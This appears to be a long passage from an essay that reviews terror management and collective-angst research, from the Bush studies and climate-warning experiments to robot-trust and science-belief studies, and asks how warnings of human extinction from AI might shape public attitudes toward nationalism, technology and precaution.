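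About a third of the participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. The team had recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and non-religious people, so the national proportion may be somewhat different. The participants who expected the world to end didn't all mean extinction. Billet explained in an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people think of the collapse of civilisation or the destruction of the planet, and others of a transformation that leads to a utopia.

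Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). Participants said how serious the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem or imposing martial law (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

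People who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more serious and were more willing to support extreme action. People who thought humans would cause it also saw the risks as more serious, while those who thought a supernatural force would cause it were less willing to support extreme action. These relationships remained after controlling for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies.

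These results suggest that people who expect the end soon have generally not given up. In *Apocalypse now?*, a press release from his university, UC Irvine, Billet emphasises that belief in a near end predicted more support for action, but he also says that dread of a climate apocalypse saps young people's motivation to deal with climate change. These claims are somewhat at odds, though both could be true of different people, and his survey supports only the first.

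All of these findings are correlational. Believing that the end is near may lead people to take AI more seriously, but people already frightened of AI may conclude that the end is near. A third factor, such as how much alarming news someone reads, could cause both. The survey therefore cannot show that an extinction warning would increase support for action by persuading more people that the end is near. To test that, researchers would have to give the warning to only some people and compare their responses with everyone else's.

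People who expected the end of the world to be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but were also more willing to support extreme action against it, which Petrova reports the researchers found puzzling. Billet's comments to DW suggest an explanation. Someone who believes that a utopia will follow, and that they will help bring it about, can face threats that distress other people. Such a person might want dramatic measures because they see themselves as part of a great struggle. This is close to terror management theory's idea that a worldview makes danger easier to bear, but the survey did not measure thoughts of death, so it cannot show that fear of death is involved.

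The findings may also apply less well to AI than to risks in general. With participants divided between five kinds of risk, only about 280 people would have read about technology, and that category also included disinformation. A correlation from a group that size has a margin of error of about 0.12, so a weak relationship could disappear or double by chance. Extreme action also includes more than precaution. Someone who wants to spend a fifth of the national budget on AI risk may have in mind a treaty to halt development, or a crash programme to build a safe system before another country builds a dangerous one.

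Together, the survey and the experiments by Lifshin's team suggest that the people who find extinction easiest to accept may not be the most eager to prevent it. Believers in a soul were less resistant to an article about the end of humanity, and many of them also believe in a God who could decide when it happens. In the survey, people who expected a supernatural end were less willing to support extreme action. The results come from different participants and questions, so the connection is only a hypothesis. But a pollster who asked only whether people believed a warning about AI could count them as persuaded even if they thought the outcome was beyond human control.

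## Do warnings of a shared catastrophe make people more nationalistic?

People who accept that AI could end humanity might want every country to stop developing it together, or they might want their own country to build it first. Terror management researchers have reported evidence for both kinds of reaction. In some experiments, thinking about death increased Americans' support for a wartime president, while in others, thinking about climate change reduced people's support for war. Most of these researchers measured attitudes related to nationalism, such as support for a leader or a war, willingness to compromise with an enemy, and feelings about minorities, rather than nationalism itself.

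### Death reminders and George W. Bush

The best-known evidence for a nationalist reaction comes from four studies that Landau, Solomon and colleagues reported in *Deliver Us From Evil* (2004). They argued that people look to a leader for protection from the fear of death, partly because a leader can keep them safe and partly because a leader can make their country seem righteous and permanent. They tested this using President Bush, whose approval rating had jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

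In October 2003, 97 students in a psychology class at Rutgers University wrote about either their own death or watching television. After a short delay, they read a paragraph praising Bush's policies on Iraq and terrorism, which described him as "a source of strength and inspiration to us all". Agreement with the paragraph averaged 4.16 out of 5 among students who had written about death and 2.09 among those who had written about television.

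That is a difference of about 2.2 standard deviations, roughly 30 times the estimate from *Many Labs 4*. Taken at face value, a few sentences about dying had a larger effect on these students than the attacks themselves had on the country. Bush's approval rating rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 90 per cent within days of the attacks, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations if opinions follow a bell curve. Students in one class probably disagree with each other less than the whole nation does, which would make any shift look bigger on this scale, but the result is still hard to believe.

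The team's other studies addressed objections, including that any unpleasant thought might have helped Bush, since television is a pleasant topic. In February 2004, the team asked 74 Rutgers students to write about death, an upcoming exam or the September 11 attacks. Those who wrote about the attacks supported Bush about as much as those who wrote about death, and both groups supported him far more than those who wrote about the exam.

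Landau's team thought the attacks had this effect because they brought death to mind. They had tested this with 46 students in Missouri about a month after the attacks, by flashing "911", "WTC" or the local telephone code on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Students shown a reference to the attacks then completed about two word fragments as death-related words, compared with 1.25 for those shown the telephone code. If this result is right, a public event can itself become a reminder of death, and AI might become one too if people heard enough warnings about it.

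The last study, in May 2004, asked 157 Brooklyn College students to rate either Bush or John Kerry, his opponent in that year's election. Kerry received higher ratings than Bush from students who had written about intense pain. Bush received higher ratings from those who had written about death, who were also more likely to say they would vote for him. Writing about death lowered Kerry's ratings, so it did not increase support for every potential leader. Landau and colleagues suggest that Bush benefited from being president, his confident, patriotic style and his aggressive approach to security, but they could not separate the effects of these factors.

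If the same thing happened with AI, frightened voters would prefer a leader who promised victory in a technological race to one who proposed patient negotiations. This prediction doesn't specify which voters would change their preference.

### A shift to the right, or stronger existing views?

Thoughts of death may push everyone to the right, or they may polarise people, making conservatives more conservative and liberals more liberal. Conservatives would move to the right in either case, so only liberals' responses can distinguish between the two possibilities.

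*Death Goes to the Polls* (Burke, Kosloff and Landau, 2013), a meta-analysis of political experiments, found support for both a shift to the right and a strengthening of existing views. The average correlation was .22 for the shift to the right (about 0.45 standard deviations) and .35 for the strengthening of existing views (about 0.75 standard deviations), and the two did not differ significantly. Across all the political attitudes in the meta-analysis, the average was .50, or about 1.15 standard deviations.

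The Bush studies fit neither pattern neatly. The students were slightly liberal on average, and after writing about death they moved towards a conservative president, which looks like a shift to the right. But they did not describe themselves as more conservative. In the Brooklyn study, the effect was also about the same for liberals and conservatives, whereas under the second pattern many liberals would have moved towards Kerry.

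Even a clear shift to the right would be a poor guide to people's views on AI policy. Some people on the right want their country to beat China at AI whatever the consequences, while others distrust technology companies and would welcome restrictions on them.

These averages also deserve less trust than their size suggests, because the meta-analysis drew on published studies whose effects selective reporting has inflated. Large replications have since found no increase in patriotism after reminders of death. They measured attitudes toward the country rather than its leader, so they do not directly contradict the Bush studies. Still, it would be strange if thinking about death greatly changed Americans' view of their president but barely changed their view of America.

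Landau and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation for their results, that people rally round their leader when they face a common enemy. They cite Gallup figures showing that Franklin Roosevelt's approval rating rose by 12 points after Pearl Harbor and John F. Kennedy's by 13 after the Cuban missile crisis. But none of the students who described their own death mentioned terrorism or war, and the Brooklyn study did not mention terrorism either. The team added that a common enemy unites people who used to disagree, whereas thoughts of death usually make people harsher towards those who disagree with them. That last argument fits poorly with their own data, because liberal students warmed to a conservative president, which looks very much like the unity a common enemy produces.

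### Climate change and a shared fate

A danger to everyone might unite people across borders instead. Pyszczynski, Motyl and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in three experiments in *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War*. In one, described in Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War*, 56 American students said how strongly they would support a war with Iran. Students who had thought about their own death were more supportive than others, but this difference disappeared if they had also thought about the global consequences of climate change. Another experiment had a similar result.

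The third study took place in January 2009, during an Israeli invasion of Gaza, with 100 Muslim students who were Palestinian citizens of Israel. Half first thought about their own death. All the students then rated statements about coexistence with Israeli Jews, such as "we need to find a way to live in peace with the Jews", and afterward answered 11 questions about common humanity, such as whether all people share a human bond.

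In the experiment that produced the most striking result, thinking about both death and climate change increased support for peace among students with a strong sense of common humanity. Among those with a weak sense of it, support fell, though only marginally.

The proposed explanation is that people who think about death defend whichever group they have in mind, usually their nation or religion. A threat to the whole planet reminds them that they share a fate with everyone else, so the group they defend becomes humanity, which includes Iranians and Israelis. The lecture slides *What can Terror Management Theory tell us* list this "shared fate" as one way of redirecting the fear of death, alongside compassionate religious values and a sense of common humanity. Landau's team had rejected much the same process as an explanation for Bush's popularity, though here the threat doesn't come from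 a human enemy.

The result has other possible explanations. Someone who has just thought about droughts and floods may decide that a war with Iran is a waste of money. Climate change might also, like the apocalyptic video that Rihs and colleagues used, make the nation's future look so uncertain that people see little point in defending it. These explanations would account for weaker support for war, but they don't explain greater warmth towards an enemy as easily. The increased support for peace among some of the Palestinian students therefore fits the shared-fate account better.

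That evidence is also fragile, because the students answered the questions about common humanity last, after thinking about death and giving their views on peace. Someone who had just endorsed peace with Israeli Jews might well have felt obliged to agree that all people are linked. If so, support for peace would have raised the common humanity scores, rather than the reverse. Measuring those beliefs a week or two earlier would have avoided the problem.

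The Iran experiment had only 56 students. If they were divided equally among the four conditions (reminded of death or not, and of climate change or not), there were 14 in each. To produce a significant result with groups that small, the reminder of climate change would have had to alter the effect of thinking about death by more than one standard deviation. Pyszczynski and colleagues claim only that awareness of climate change can reduce support for war "at least under some circumstances".

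It is also unclear whether thoughts of death reliably increase support for violence. In the first of three experiments in *Does the Awareness of Mortality Shape People's Openness to Violence and Conflict?*, thoughts of death had no significant effect on Australian students' support for extremist violence. This is only loosely comparable with the Iran experiment, because extremist violence is much less respectable than a war declared by one's own government. But if thoughts of death cause little hostility, a shared threat can't reduce that hostility by much.

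### When one's own group might die out

People can also fear for their group's future without thinking about their own death. Psychologists call this fear "collective angst". A French speaker in Quebec, for example, might worry that the language will vanish in two centuries. A warning of human extinction could cause collective angst even in readers who think extinction is far off and so aren't reminded of their own death.

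Michael Wohl, Nyla Branscombe and Stephen Reysen examined collective angst in four studies published in 2010. In the first, people felt more angst when the researchers suggested that their group might disappear, either physically or as a culture. In the second, French Canadians who felt more angst about the threat from English Canada had a stronger desire to strengthen their own group. In the last two, Jewish participants who said they thought about the Holocaust more, or whom the researchers reminded of it, also had a stronger desire to strengthen their group.

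People can strengthen their own group without attacking another, for example by teaching their children a minority language. Whether collective angst leads to hostility seems to depend on what people think would make their group safer. The clearest evidence of this comes from Israel.

*Extinction threat and reciprocal threat reduction* (2013) reports two experiments that varied what Israelis believed about their country's ability to cope with a nuclear-armed Iran. The threat of extinction made participants less willing to compromise with Hamas in the first experiment and more willing to compromise with the Palestinian Authority in the second. Collective angst accompanied both changes.

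The researchers' explanation is that Israelis expected a deal with the Palestinian Authority, but not one with Hamas, to reduce the danger from Iran. They call this belief reciprocal threat reduction. On this account, fear motivates people to protect their group, and their beliefs about the world determine whether they do so by making concessions or refusing them.

The two opposite results come from separate experiments, not from one that randomly assigned Israelis to questions about Hamas or the Palestinian Authority, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the reversal. The researchers also manipulated only how threatening Iran seemed, not how much collective angst people felt, so people who became more anxious might have changed their minds about compromise for some other reason, such as anger or a loss of trust in the government.

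Even so, the experiments suggest that measuring how frightened people are may not be enough to predict how they will react to AI. Two readers who are equally worried about their country's survival could draw opposite conclusions about a treaty because only one of them expects the other side to keep to it.

### Later evidence from climate warnings

The British experiments by Shanaah and colleagues give a better idea of how an actual warning affects people, because they were much larger and did not ask anyone to write about dying. In all three, some participants read 18 facts about what climate change would do to Britain, including a forecast that heat deaths would rise by more than 500 per cent by the 2080s, and saw a map of areas threatened by the sea. The others read facts such as the length of the River Severn and saw a map of national parks. After a delay, both groups rated how positively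 they felt about various minorities on a scale from 1 to 10.

People who read the climate facts reported between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations more negative emotion than those who read about rivers and birds, but they did not become more hostile on average. In the first experiment, they rated Muslims and Pakistanis at 6.03, compared with 5.96 in the control group. In the second, they rated them at 5.85, compared with 5.96. An average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation would probably have shown up among the 1,738 participants.

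This is the strongest evidence against the idea that an alarming message about a large-scale danger generally turns people against outsiders. It also contradicts a 2012 study by Immo Fritsche and his colleagues, in which a nearly identical warning made people much harsher towards groups such as drug dealers and violent offenders. That study had only 55 participants, and the effect did not reappear in any of the three larger experiments. Shanaah and colleagues suggest that the new participants already rated these groups so low that the ratings had little room to fall. That may be part of the reason, but effects in this field have often disappeared in larger samples.

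As the control account predicts, the effect depended on how confident people were that Britain could tackle climate change. In the first experiment, the warning lowered ratings of Muslims and Pakistanis by about one point among people who scored 2 out of 7 for confidence, and raised those ratings by about 0.6 points among the most confident.

There are reasons to be cautious about this pattern. In the first experiment, the team had preregistered a plan to average the ratings of ten minorities, but instead focused on two, Muslims and Pakistanis, arguing that the public sees them as more of a challenge to national unity. They disclosed the change and reported the results for the other groups. But the p-values for the pattern in the three experiments were .029, .024 and .045, all in the range where results produced by chance or flexible analysis tend to fall. The equivalent result for climate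 refugees was significant only once.

The researchers re-examined their first experiment and found the pattern among people who were less authoritarian than average and identified less with the UK, but not among people who were more authoritarian and identified more with the UK. In that experiment, the warning also had no detectable effect of this kind on how people rated their own group, White British people. If the pattern is real, it is a change in attitudes to outsiders among people who do not normally feel very patriotic, which does not fit the usual picture of a nationalist backlash.

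King and Williamson (2024), in *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, got a different result with 273 students at an American university. They reported that reminders of death and reminders of climate change both made students more hostile to outsiders and less favourable to protecting the environment. This would mean that climate change acts like any other reminder of death and does not bring people together. But their conference abstract gives no effect sizes and does not say which outsiders the students judged. With about 90 students per group, the study could reliably have detected only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. For now it is much weaker evidence than the British experiments.

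The British and American teams differed from Pyszczynski's team in more than sample size. Shanaah and colleagues described what climate change would do to Britain, which gave their participants a reason to think about their own nation's survival. Pyszczynski and colleagues asked people to think about the whole world. Comparing the two studies can't show whether this explains the different results, because the teams also measured different attitudes in different countries and years. People may stop seeing a danger as shared when a warning focuses on their own country.

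### Naming humanity or naming a rival

Someone warning about AI might say that a system nobody can control could kill people in every country, or that China could use advanced AI to destroy the United States. An American reader might find the two warnings equally frightening, but only the second describes an enemy attacking their country in particular.

Like the September 11 reminders in the Bush studies, the second warning brings death to mind and gives readers a reason to support a confident leader who promises to defend the country. Under the control account, readers should be most hostile if they fear their own country is falling behind. A reader who felt collective angst would feel it about the United States, and would probably want more American data centres and fewer concessions.

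On the shared-fate account, the first warning should make readers more willing to cooperate with China, at least if they already feel some bond with the rest of humanity. The *Statement on AI Risk* is a warning of this kind, since it mentions no country. But it is still a reminder of death, so it could also make readers more attached to their own country, even though it gives them no enemy to blame.

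Climate change may also be a misleading comparison. Global warming is an unintended effect of other activities, whereas identifiable companies in particular countries are building AI deliberately, and their governments want them to succeed. A reader told that AI could kill everyone may therefore ask who is building it and think of a rival country, even if the warning doesn't mention one. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Kennedy's approval rating rose as it would have in a more ordinary confrontation, even though a nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for Americans and Russians alike.

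The Israeli experiments suggest that people's beliefs about cooperation might determine which of these reactions they have. If the danger is that AI escapes human control, an agreement with China would make Americans safer, provided that both sides kept to it. A frightened reader who believes this has a selfish reason to compromise, but one who expects China to cheat has a selfish reason to race. If reciprocal threat reduction works for AI as it seemed to work for Iran, people who want a treaty would do better to explain how inspectors could catch a violation than to describe extinction in more frightening detail.

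None of these experiments used AI as the threat, so they have not tested whether an AI warning makes people more nationalistic or whether naming a rival in the warning matters. Those predictions are inferences from research on terrorism, climate change and Iran. Nuclear weapons might be a closer parallel, because they endanger everyone and belong to rival states. But Kause et al. (2026) mapped the research on what people believe and feel about nuclear weapons and found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community.

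The evidence gives a reason to check whether warnings affect some readers differently from others. Suppose half the readers of a warning about humanity had a strong sense of common humanity, and the warning therefore made them 0.2 standard deviations more willing to cooperate with China, while it made the other half less willing by the same amount. A pollster would find no average change and might report that the warning had no effect on nationalism, even though the gap between the two halves had grown by 0.4 standard deviations.

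## Do reminders of death strengthen faith in science and technology?

People can hope to live on through their country, but someone who cares little about theirs may take similar comfort from human progress. If thoughts of death make people cling to that comfort, an extinction warning could make some readers more enthusiastic about AI. A few experiments point this way, but most of them measured confidence in science or hopes for a kinder society, not techno-optimism.

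Techno-optimism offers much of what a worldview is supposed to offer. An engineer who improves a battery adds to a body of knowledge that will keep growing after she dies, which is a form of symbolic immortality. Some techno-optimists also hope AI will help medicine slow or stop ageing. Religions promise life after death, but these techno-optimists hope to avoid dying, or at least to delay it for a very long time.

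A warning of extinction from AI reminds people of death and also implies that progress could kill them. Both give people who draw comfort from progress a reason to defend it.

### Belief in science

In *Scientific faith* (2013), Farias, Newheiser and colleagues tested whether science can comfort non-religious people as religion comforts believers. They wrote a ten-item questionnaire on belief in science, with statements such as "Science is the most efficient means of attaining truth". Sixty staff and students at two British universities, most of them not religious, wrote about either death or dental pain, then completed a mood questionnaire followed by the one on belief in science.

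People who had written about death averaged 3.94 out of 6 on belief in science, while those who had written about dental pain averaged 3.41. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, but the sample was so small that the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1.

The team had predicted that thoughts of death would not increase belief in scientific determinism, the view that genes and upbringing determine how people behave. They reasoned that people find little comfort in that idea. The increase was not statistically significant, but at about 0.36 standard deviations it was more than half as large as the increase in belief in science. An experiment with 60 people is too small to show that only one of these effects is real.

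In a separate study, Farias and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 52 rowers who were about to race and 48 who were training. Those about to race scored 0.57 standard deviations higher on belief in science. If an upcoming race has about the same effect as writing about one's own death, the cause may be stress in general. But the researchers did not randomly assign rowers to race or train, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

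A much larger, preregistered experiment found no evidence that reminders of death lead people to find more meaning in science. *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat* (Zarzeczna and Preston, 2025) analysed answers from 697 non-religious people in Britain and the United States. It measured "spirituality of science", the feeling that science gives a person deep meaning and a connection to something larger. The average score was 4.61 out of 7 after writing about death and 4.52 after writing about dental pain, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations (interval −0.07 to 0.22). The Bayes factor was about 7 to 1 against an effect.

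Zarzeczna and Preston measured belief in science before people wrote about death and used it only to see who might react most, so their study did not directly repeat the British experiment. The theory's defenders could argue that the chance to declare faith in science may have buffered people against the reminder of death. But a short questionnaire would then have to cancel the whole effect, and most of the field's experiments begin with questionnaires of some kind.

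Zarzeczna and Preston also read what people had written. Of those who wrote about death, 35 per cent described feeling anxious about it and 29 per cent said they were not afraid, while 56 per cent of those who wrote about dental pain described feeling anxious about it. Dental pain, supposedly the milder topic, may be more frightening than death, at least for non-religious people. Excluding the people who said they did not fear death barely changed the result.

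Even if the original finding is right, belief in science is a poor measure of enthusiasm about AI. Farias and colleagues point out that someone can trust science and still be deeply pessimistic about the future. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, presumably trusts science, and he signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. A reader whose faith in science grew after a warning might put more trust in the scientists who issued it.

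### Belief in progress

Bastiaan Rutjens, a Dutch psychologist, and his colleagues studied belief in progress, which is closer to techno-optimism. In the first of three experiments in *Things will get better* (2009), people who had thought about death disagreed more strongly with an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. In the second, reading that essay made thoughts of death come to mind more easily. In the third, strengthening people's belief in progress weakened the effect of a reminder of death on those thoughts and made people less defensive about an essay that threatened their worldview.

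The essay did not distinguish technological progress from moral progress. *Start making sense*, a doctoral thesis (Rutjens, 2012), describes two later studies that did. In one, 85 students each read one of three essays, which dismissed moral progress, dismissed technological progress or complained about the Dutch railways. They then completed word fragments, 11 of which could become death-related words. Students completed an average of 5.72 of these as death-related words after reading the essay on moral progress, compared with 4.68 after the one on technological progress and 4.54 after the one on railways. The difference between the moral and technological progress groups fell just short of statistical significance.

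The other study used a representative sample of 276 Dutch adults. After writing about either death or dental pain, they rated how much moral and technological decline or progress they expected over the next decade, on scales from −10 to +10. Among less religious people, writing about death raised expectations of moral progress by about two points. It had no significant effect among more religious people, perhaps because they had their faith to rely on. Expectations about technology did not change significantly in either group. Nearly everyone expected technology to advance, but the average rating was well below the maximum, so it had room to rise.

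*A march to a better world* (2016), which Pyszczynski co-wrote, reports the same pattern. It attributes the lack of an effect among religious people mainly to Protestants, who were the least optimistic about humanity's future.

If these results hold up, thinking about death makes secular people more hopeful that humans will behave better but does not strengthen their faith in technology. When Rutjens asked participants what moral progress meant to them, many mentioned tolerance, cooperation and concern for others. A warning about AI could therefore make a secular reader more hopeful about an international agreement than about the technology. This is speculative, partly because the hope was modest. Among non-religious participants, 53 per cent of those who wrote about death still expected moral decline, compared with 72 per cent of those who wrote about dental pain.

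Feeling helpless seems to have a different effect from thinking about death. In another chapter of his thesis, Rutjens describes an experiment in which 94 students recalled a bad event that they either could or could not control, then gave reasons why the future is controllable or uncontrollable. Those made to feel less in control gave higher priority to funding research on stem cells and nanotechnology, and were keener on hybrid and electric cars as a way to cut carbon emissions. Forty-three of the 94 students then drew lines showing how they expected technology to develop by 2100. The lines rose by an average of 17.8 millimetres among those made to feel less in control and 14.1 millimetres among the others.

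This fits the view in In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* that science can restore a sense of order when people feel threatened. It also fits the control account better than the death account. AI warnings often say that humans may lose control, so they might increase faith in technology even if thoughts of death do not. But the students were choosing between technologies that promised to solve problems, and nobody had told them that nanotechnology might kill them. A reader frightened by an AI warning could put their faith in AI safety research or in a friendly AI that would stop a dangerous one, or they could want less AI.

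### The hope of not dying

Indefinite life extension is the idea that medicine could one day keep people alive for as long as they like, barring accidents. It is the part of techno-optimism most directly concerned with death, and it could affect people's defences much as belief in an afterlife does.

Researchers asked 360 atheists to consider either a supernatural afterlife or medical treatment that would extend life indefinitely. Some in each group also thought about their own death. Thinking about death made the atheists defend their secular worldview more strongly if they had considered an afterlife, but not if they had considered life extension, apparently because the idea of a medical escape from death made the defence unnecessary. With about 90 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between the two groups in the effect of thinking about death,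 so it needs repeating.

Religious people might have less use for indefinite life extension, since they already expect to survive death. Lifshin, Helm and colleagues, in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*, note that earlier research found that women and more religious people viewed life extension more negatively. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, reported that belief in an afterlife and support for forestalling death affect each other. Both findings would make sense if people treat an afterlife and life extension as partial substitutes.

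When a reader who expects AI to cure ageing sees an extinction warning, the hope of a much longer life might make them less nationalistic, as it made the atheists less defensive. The same hope would give them a strong reason to oppose a pause in AI development, because they might not live to see a cure that arrived ten years late. This is an ordinary argument about the harm of delay and does not depend on any unconscious defence. Someone who wanted a pause would need to show that the reduction in risk was worth the wait.

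### When thoughts of death turn people against science

Science can also take comfort away by describing a universe with no purpose. *Death and Science* (Tracy, Hart and Martens, 2011) studied this using evolution and intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent being must have designed living things. Supporters of intelligent design present it as science, but it has no scientific evidence. In five experiments, people wrote about death or dental pain, then read a passage by the biologist Richard Dawkins defending evolution, a passage by Michael Behe defending intelligent design, or both, and rated the writers and their theories.

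The largest experiment included 832 American adults. The two passages differed only in the theory they defended and the writer's name. People who had written about death rated Dawkins and evolution 0.30 standard deviations lower than people who had written about dental pain. The effect was about the same for religious and nonreligious people, and at every level of education.

The direction of these results is more consistent than the details. In the first experiment, with psychology students, thoughts of death improved ratings of Behe and intelligent design but did not change ratings of evolution. In the second and third, with broader samples, ratings of evolution fell but those of intelligent design did not rise significantly. Tracy and colleagues suggest that psychology students were too attached to evolution to rate it lower, but say they do not know why the other participants did not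 rate intelligent design higher. A change in either set of ratings could support the prediction, which also made a positive result easier to find.

The last two experiments are the most relevant to technology. In one, some students read a passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that people can find purpose by seeking to understand their natural origins. Among these students, thoughts of death lowered ratings of intelligent design by 0.64 standard deviations, the reverse of the earlier result. In the other, 99 students recruited from natural science courses and a science library also favoured evolution more and intelligent design less after writing about death, though neither shift was significant by the usual two-sided test.

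Tracy and colleagues conclude that people who have thought about death want a theory that gives human life a purpose. Science gains support only if they find that purpose in it. The same could be true of AI. A programmer who sees building it as the great project of the age might become more committed after a warning, while a teacher who thinks AI makes human effort pointless might turn further against it. This would again be polarisation, which the larger test with patriotism did not find.

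### Surgeons, androids and coffee machines

In a few studies, researchers looked at how thoughts of death affect attitudes to machines. The most positive result comes from *Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024), an experiment on autonomous surgical robots. Its 196 participants judged a robot that looked either more or less human, some after thinking about death.

Without a reminder of death, people trusted the more human-looking robot more and were more willing to let it operate on them. Thinking about death raised trust in the less human-looking robot to about the same level, but did not increase trust in the more human-looking one. *Going under Dr. Robot's knife* therefore does not support the idea that thoughts of death make people trust intelligent machines in general. With about 49 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the reminder's effects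 on trust in the two robots only if that difference was more than half a standard deviation.

People who trust a surgical robot may still want AI development to slow down. A patient decides whether to accept one machine, with a limited job, for an operation that could save their life. Someone who has just thought about dying has an obvious reason to favor anything that might prevent it. Faster AI development is a decision for a whole society about systems that do not exist yet and that, according to an extinction warning, would make death more likely. A patient could want both a robot surgeon and a law against building superintelligence, and might even trust the robot because it is strictly regulated.

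In *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus*, MacDorman asked instead whether a machine can itself remind people of death. He was trying to explain the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. About half of his 63 volunteers, who came from an online gaming site, saw a picture of an android's head and upper body, and the rest saw a picture of a young woman. They later rated two political candidates and two foreign students, one who praised the volunteer's country and one who criticised it.

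The volunteers who saw the android showed more worldview defence. The evidence for this was not strong on any single question, but the combined difference was significant (p = .035). They also completed more word fragments with death-related words, 1.75 on average compared with 1.23, but that difference was not significant. They completed significantly more fragments with words about strangeness, such as "weird" and "creepy".

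The picture of the android may have brought death to mind because it looked like a corpse. The android was switched off and its eyes were rolled upwards, and one volunteer thought the woman in the picture seemed to be dead. A photograph of a dead or very ill person would have been a better comparison than one of a healthy young woman. The experiment gives no reason to think that a chatbot, which has no body, would bring death to mind.

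*The effects of caregiving robots on mortality salience with the elderly* (Gruber, 2020), an undergraduate thesis, tested robots that do not look human. Forty-two older people (average age 74) watched a video of either two care robots or a human carer. The two groups then completed almost the same number of death-related words (1.50 for the robots and 1.55 for the carer) and did not differ significantly in how anxious they said they were about death. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the human carer was looking after frailer people, which may have reminded viewers of death. Several people who disliked robots refused to take part, so the study may have missed the people a robot would have troubled most.

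Sonmez (2024) and two co-authors expected thoughts of death to draw people to human-like products, which can make people feel less alone and more in control. They found no such effect in two larger experiments with 219 and 172 Turkish students. The product was a tea and coffee machine with two buttons, placed either side by side like eyes or one above the other. In the second experiment, students who had read and written about death and COVID-19 completed more death-related words than the others, so the reminder seems to have worked, but it made no significant difference to which machine they liked. Most students preferred the one with eye-like buttons either way.

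Thoughts of death affected people's views of a coffee machine less than their views of a surgeon, possibly because a coffee machine cannot keep anyone alive. If that is the reason, people who have thought about death value machines that protect them, and their view of AI would depend on whether they saw it as protection or a threat.

### What drives the two sides in the AI debate?

Becker believed that people want to be heroes, meaning that they want to feel their lives matter in some lasting way. This idea fits critics' claims that AI enthusiasts want to escape death and that people who warn about AI want to play a leading role in history.

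The explanation of enthusiasts builds on the philosopher John Gray's work on progress. According to Rutjens, Gray argues that faith in progress has largely replaced religion as a source of meaning in secular societies, and that it appeals to people because it is a version of Christian salvation without God. The religion scholar Robert Geraci made a similar argument about AI in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), comparing the hope of copying minds into machines and living forever with Jewish and Christian visions of a world to come.

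In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, directed the argument at the people who issue warnings. He compared their movement to an apocalyptic cult and suggested that some people who build AI warn about it to draw attention to the importance of their own work. In Becker's terms, saving the human race would be among the most heroic roles a person could have.

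Both explanations may be true of some people, but the experiments described here cannot confirm either, since they tested students and members of the public. Becker's ideas also fit too many cases. A researcher who wants to be remembered could build the machine that cures ageing or lead the campaign to stop it from being built. They could also refuse to believe in extinction, as the believers in Lifshin's experiments tended to do after thinking about their legacy. If the wish to be remembered can lead to any of these positions, it does little to explain why someone holds a particular one.

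A person's motive for believing something does not show that the belief is false. Suppose a biologist believes that AI will cure ageing because she cannot bear that her father is dying. Whether she is right depends on how cells age and what AI systems can do, not on her grief. Likewise, a campaigner who enjoys feeling heroic could be right that AI is dangerous. Farias and colleagues make this point about their own findings, writing that people's tendency to cling to science "carries no judgment on the value of science as a method".

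Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Most readers cannot judge how dangerous AI is, so they rely on experts. An expert who would believe in the danger whatever the evidence showed would be a poor guide to it, as would one who believed in a cure for ageing on the same terms. A sensible reader would give less weight to how sure such experts sound and more to evidence that others can check, such as tests of what AI systems do.

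## Do reminders of death lead people to deny a danger or to guard against it?

Someone who has just read that AI could kill them might dismiss the warning or want something done about it, and terror management theory allows for both. Researchers have studied these responses mostly with climate change and infectious disease. AI is more like climate change, because one person's precautions do little to protect that person.

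### Why a frightening message might lead to denial

Dickinson (2009), in *The People Paradox*, questioned campaigners' frequent assumption that people who learn more about a danger will do more about it. She argued that if a message about climate change makes people think about death, they will first use proximal defences. They might deny that the climate is changing or that humans are responsible, or they might accept both facts but place the worst effects so far in the future that they no longer feel in danger. People who respond in this last way would tell a pollster that they believe in climate change, yet would see no need for urgent action.

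Dickinson expected that once people were no longer consciously thinking about death, they would strive harder for whatever earns respect in their culture. In a rich society that could mean buying a bigger car, which would add to the problem. She also expected them to become more hostile to other groups and less critical of leaders who share their views. Such defences can put people in danger. Dickinson cites an experiment in which people who took pride in their driving drove faster and more recklessly after a reminder of death.

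These were predictions, and Dickinson knew of no study that had tested whether information about climate change brings death to mind. Her closest example of denial was a finding that people who watched the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* afterwards thought extreme events less likely. That could be a defence against the fear of death, but the viewers may have decided that the film was far-fetched.

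Smith, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality management and climate action*, found 44 studies from 2000 to 2020 that applied the theory to the environment. Some fit Dickinson's predictions. In one, climate messages that mentioned death led materialistic people to make more materialistic consumer choices, but led environmentally minded people to make greener ones. In another, a threatening climate message made Austrians less willing to act in environmentally friendly ways but had no significant effect on Argentinians.

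The closest parallel with AI comes from three 2016 experiments on nuclear power, which its critics also consider too dangerous. Reminders of a nuclear accident increased support for nuclear energy among people with negative attitudes to environmental protection, and in one experiment the effect was still there 12 days later. Ordinary reminders of death had a similar effect, which can't be explained by supporters of nuclear power going over the arguments for it when they think about an accident. If the result holds up, a warning about AI could make some people more supportive of AI.

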